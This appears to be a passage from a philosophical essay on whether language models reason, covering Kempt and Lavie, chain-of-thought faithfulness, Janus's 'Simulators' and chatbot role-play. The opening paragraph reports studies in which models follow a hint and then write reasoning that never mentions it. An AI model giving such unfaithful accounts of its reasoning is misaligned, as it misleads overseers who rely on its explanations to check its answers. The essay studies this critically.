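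Levy and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which sounds convincing, from a faithful one, which describes what led to the answer. They cite several studies in which models' written reasoning left out something that had affected the answer. For example, a model might follow a hint in the question and then write an argument that never mentions the hint. Each step of the argument could be sound, and a reader could use it to check the answer, but it would still give the wrong reason the model chose that answer.

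### Imitating someone who thinks aloud

An algorithm specifies its steps, so we know what to look for when we ask whether a model runs it. Reasoning is harder to pin down. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, take it to be the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. They argue that this can be purely a matter of behaviour:

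1. Anything that solves problems or produces new information by its own intellectual capacity reasons.
2. Understanding is useful for this but not always necessary.
3. Some language models do this by imitating a person who thinks aloud, and using what they have written to continue, test and correct their work.
4. Therefore, these models reason, though they only simulate human reasoning.

Kempt and Lavie support the second step by pointing out that people often reason without much understanding. They say that children learn to reason partly by copying others, that adults use shortcuts whose principles they couldn't explain, and that most people don't reason like Aristotle. They compare what the models do to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called fast thinking, which relies on experience and intuition instead of careful analysis.

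They don't think the models reason the way people do. They call the models' reasoning brittle because, without common sense or experience of the world, a model can make a mistake that no person would make, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They see little reason at present to believe that the written steps put into words a similar chain of reasoning inside the network, and they count the imitation itself as reasoning.

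This makes their argument depend more heavily on the third step than they acknowledge. When a model multiplies two long numbers and needs the results it has written down, its imitation of working aloud does solve the problem. But when it writes out a search of one maze and then solves a different one, something other than the imitated search finds the path. Kempt and Lavie mention experiments in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as written reasoning. They discuss these results as a safety problem, but the results are also a problem for the claim that imitating a thinker does the reasoning. If a model can replace its written reasoning with filler and still get the answer, whatever reasoning it does must happen outside the written text.

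*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a 2025 position paper by Kambhampati and others, objects to treating such text as thought. It criticises the excitement over the "aha" that DeepSeek's R1 model sometimes wrote partway through a problem, as if it had suddenly seen the solution. It also criticises researchers who take longer traces as a sign of greater effort. The model trained on mazes without loops supports the second criticism, because on the mazes with scattered walls the length of its traces was almost unrelated to how long A* would have searched.

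These objections concern what the text shows, and they would be much weaker against a model whose written steps demonstrably led to its answers. Block's machine raises a different problem, because it could also print a sensible chain of thought by looking it up. If reasoning is purely behavioural, the machine reasons. Kempt and Lavie could deny that it uses its own intellectual capacity, since its programmers did the thinking, but then their account would have to cover what happens inside a reasoner as well as how it behaves.

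### Whether reasoning requires more

Felin and Holweg argued in 2024 that statistical learning from data isn't enough for reasoning. As Kempt and Lavie present their view, people reason with beliefs about what causes what, and hold some of these beliefs before they see the relevant data. These beliefs let us recognise that some events are impossible and reject reports that they happened. Language models have no basis for such beliefs because they lack grounding, the connection that experience gives between words and the world.

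Suppose one towel takes an hour to dry on a washing line, and someone asks how long three towels take. Someone who knows why towels dry will say about an hour, as long as there is room on the line. If the question were instead about a cook who takes an hour to make a cake and makes three, one after another, the answer would be three hours. Felin and Holweg would expect a system without causal beliefs to confuse such questions because their wording is similar.

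Kempt and Lavie reply that models can already correct many of their own mistakes, and that if they became as reliable as people, a lack of causal beliefs would no longer explain how they differ from us. But this reply is about performance, and a critic could accept it and still say that a model which always got the towels right would be a very good imitation of a reasoner.

The disagreement is mainly about whether causal beliefs and understanding are part of reasoning or only make it more reliable. Both sides agree that current models lack grounding and make strange mistakes. Kempt and Lavie conclude that the models' reasoning is brittle, while the critics conclude that it isn't reasoning in the full sense. Measuring how often models solve problems could not settle which conclusion is right. The critics need a premise like the one Searle and Harnad rely on for minds, namely that the real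 process has some essential property the simulation lacks.

Researchers can still investigate part of the dispute. Kempt and Lavie describe Felin and Holweg as contrasting reasoning with computation, understood as a relation between inputs and outputs. But that relation is only a function, and two networks could compute it differently. One might have a variable for whether the towels dry at the same time and use it to choose an answer, while the other might have learned the usual answer to questions about towels. Researchers could in principle use interventions to tell them apart. If reasoning requires experience of wet towels, having the variable won't be enough. But if a reasoner only has to represent causes and use them, a network trained on text might qualify.

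Another possible requirement for reasoning is sensitivity to reasons. A juror who reads a sound argument for acquittal, but acquits because she likes the defendant's face, hasn't reasoned her way to the verdict. Similarly, a model meets this requirement only if the considerations it writes down actually lead to its conclusion. The models with shuffled maze traces don't meet it, and neither does a model that follows a hint but gives another reason. A model that works through a program line by line may meet it. Running an algorithm similarly requires that earlier steps bring about later ones. Reasoning may require more, if a reasoner must also grasp that the premises support the conclusion.

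Some reasoning consists only of steps. A person can go from "all A are B" and "all B are C" to "all A are C" without knowing what the letters stand for. If a model's internal or written steps follow this rule and lead to its answer, it carries out the inference, just as it can carry out column addition. Van Rooij and others (2024), whom Kempt and Lavie also discuss, argue that recreating human thinking as a whole with present methods would take impossibly large resources. Even if they are right, a system that couldn't reproduce all human reasoning could still perform a simple inference.

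### The network, the text and the character

People sometimes say that a language model doesn't reason but simulates characters who do. The idea owes much to *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. The essay compares a model that predicts text to the laws of physics. Those laws determine how a scene develops, whether it contains people or rocks, but they aren't one of the things in the scene. Similarly, the network determines how a text continues, and Janus calls the characters in the text simulacra. They can have goals and make plans, but Janus insists that "none of these simulacra are the algorithm itself". Several can appear at once, and they can vanish when the scene changes, while the network stays the same.

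Suppose that a model continues a story in which a teacher adds 27 and 35 on a blackboard. She writes the 2, carries the 1 and arrives at 62. Who, if anyone, has added in columns? The network produces each token in a separate pass, and one of these passes may add 7 and 5. If the carry reaches the next digit only through the text, though, no single pass runs the whole method. The network and its growing text do so together, provided that the written carry affects what comes next. Someone could test this by changing the 1 on the blackboard to a 0 and checking whether the next digit becomes 5. (In a story, the model might instead have a pupil point out the mistake, which would make the result harder to interpret.)

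The teacher adds in the story, but whether she adds outside it depends on what "the teacher" refers to. If it refers to the tokens and activations that keep track of her and her sum, she would resemble a guest program on a host computer, and she would perform the addition if those tokens and activations did. But if the story only says that she did the sum and wrote 62, there may be no steps that belong to her, and the network might have found the number by a completely different method.

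The mismatch can also go the other way, with the network correctly doing a sum that a pupil in the story gets wrong. If the pupil forgets the carry and writes 52, the network may have had to work out 62 first to invent a believable mistake. Similarly, a detective novelist often starts with the murderer and works back to the clues, while the detective reasons from the clues to the murderer.

Readers of Janus's essay have disagreed about whether it makes a claim about the inside of the network. According to a comment on the later forum post *llms cannot usefully be moral patients*, Habryka thinks the essay's "core thesis is wrong", and Turner doesn't find it useful to think of language models as "simulating stuff". One objection is that a network often couldn't predict a text by imitating whoever wrote it. For example, someone might multiply the primes 89 and 97, then write the product, 8,633,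 before the two primes. A network that predicts this text in order has to factor 8,633, which is harder than multiplying and needs a different algorithm.

Others have replied that this objection misreads the essay. On their reading, the simulation is the growing text, and each new token is one step. The network supplies the rule for each step, but the essay does not specify how the network applies it. The network could look up the next token, work it out by a general method or do something else. They therefore prefer to say that a network produces simulations, not that it is one.

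If they are right, saying that a model simulates a reasoner doesn't imply that no reasoning takes place, because it doesn't specify how the model finds the reasoner's next word. It also doesn't imply that the model reasons the way the simulated reasoner does. The primes example supports both conclusions, since the network has to solve a real problem, but not the one the writer solved.

In a 2023 paper that describes chatbots as playing roles, Shanahan and others give the example of a chatbot playing twenty questions. The chatbot may say that it has thought of an object and then answer questions about it. No object appears in the text, so the answers may have nothing to depend on except the earlier answers. If the player gives up and asks the chatbot to reveal the object several times from the same point, it may name a different one each time, always consistent with its earlier answers. The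 character played by the chatbot claims to have chosen an object, but neither the network nor the text has determined which one. If the chatbot had first written the object's name in a part of the text hidden from the player, its later answers could have depended on that word, and the network and the text together would have made a choice.
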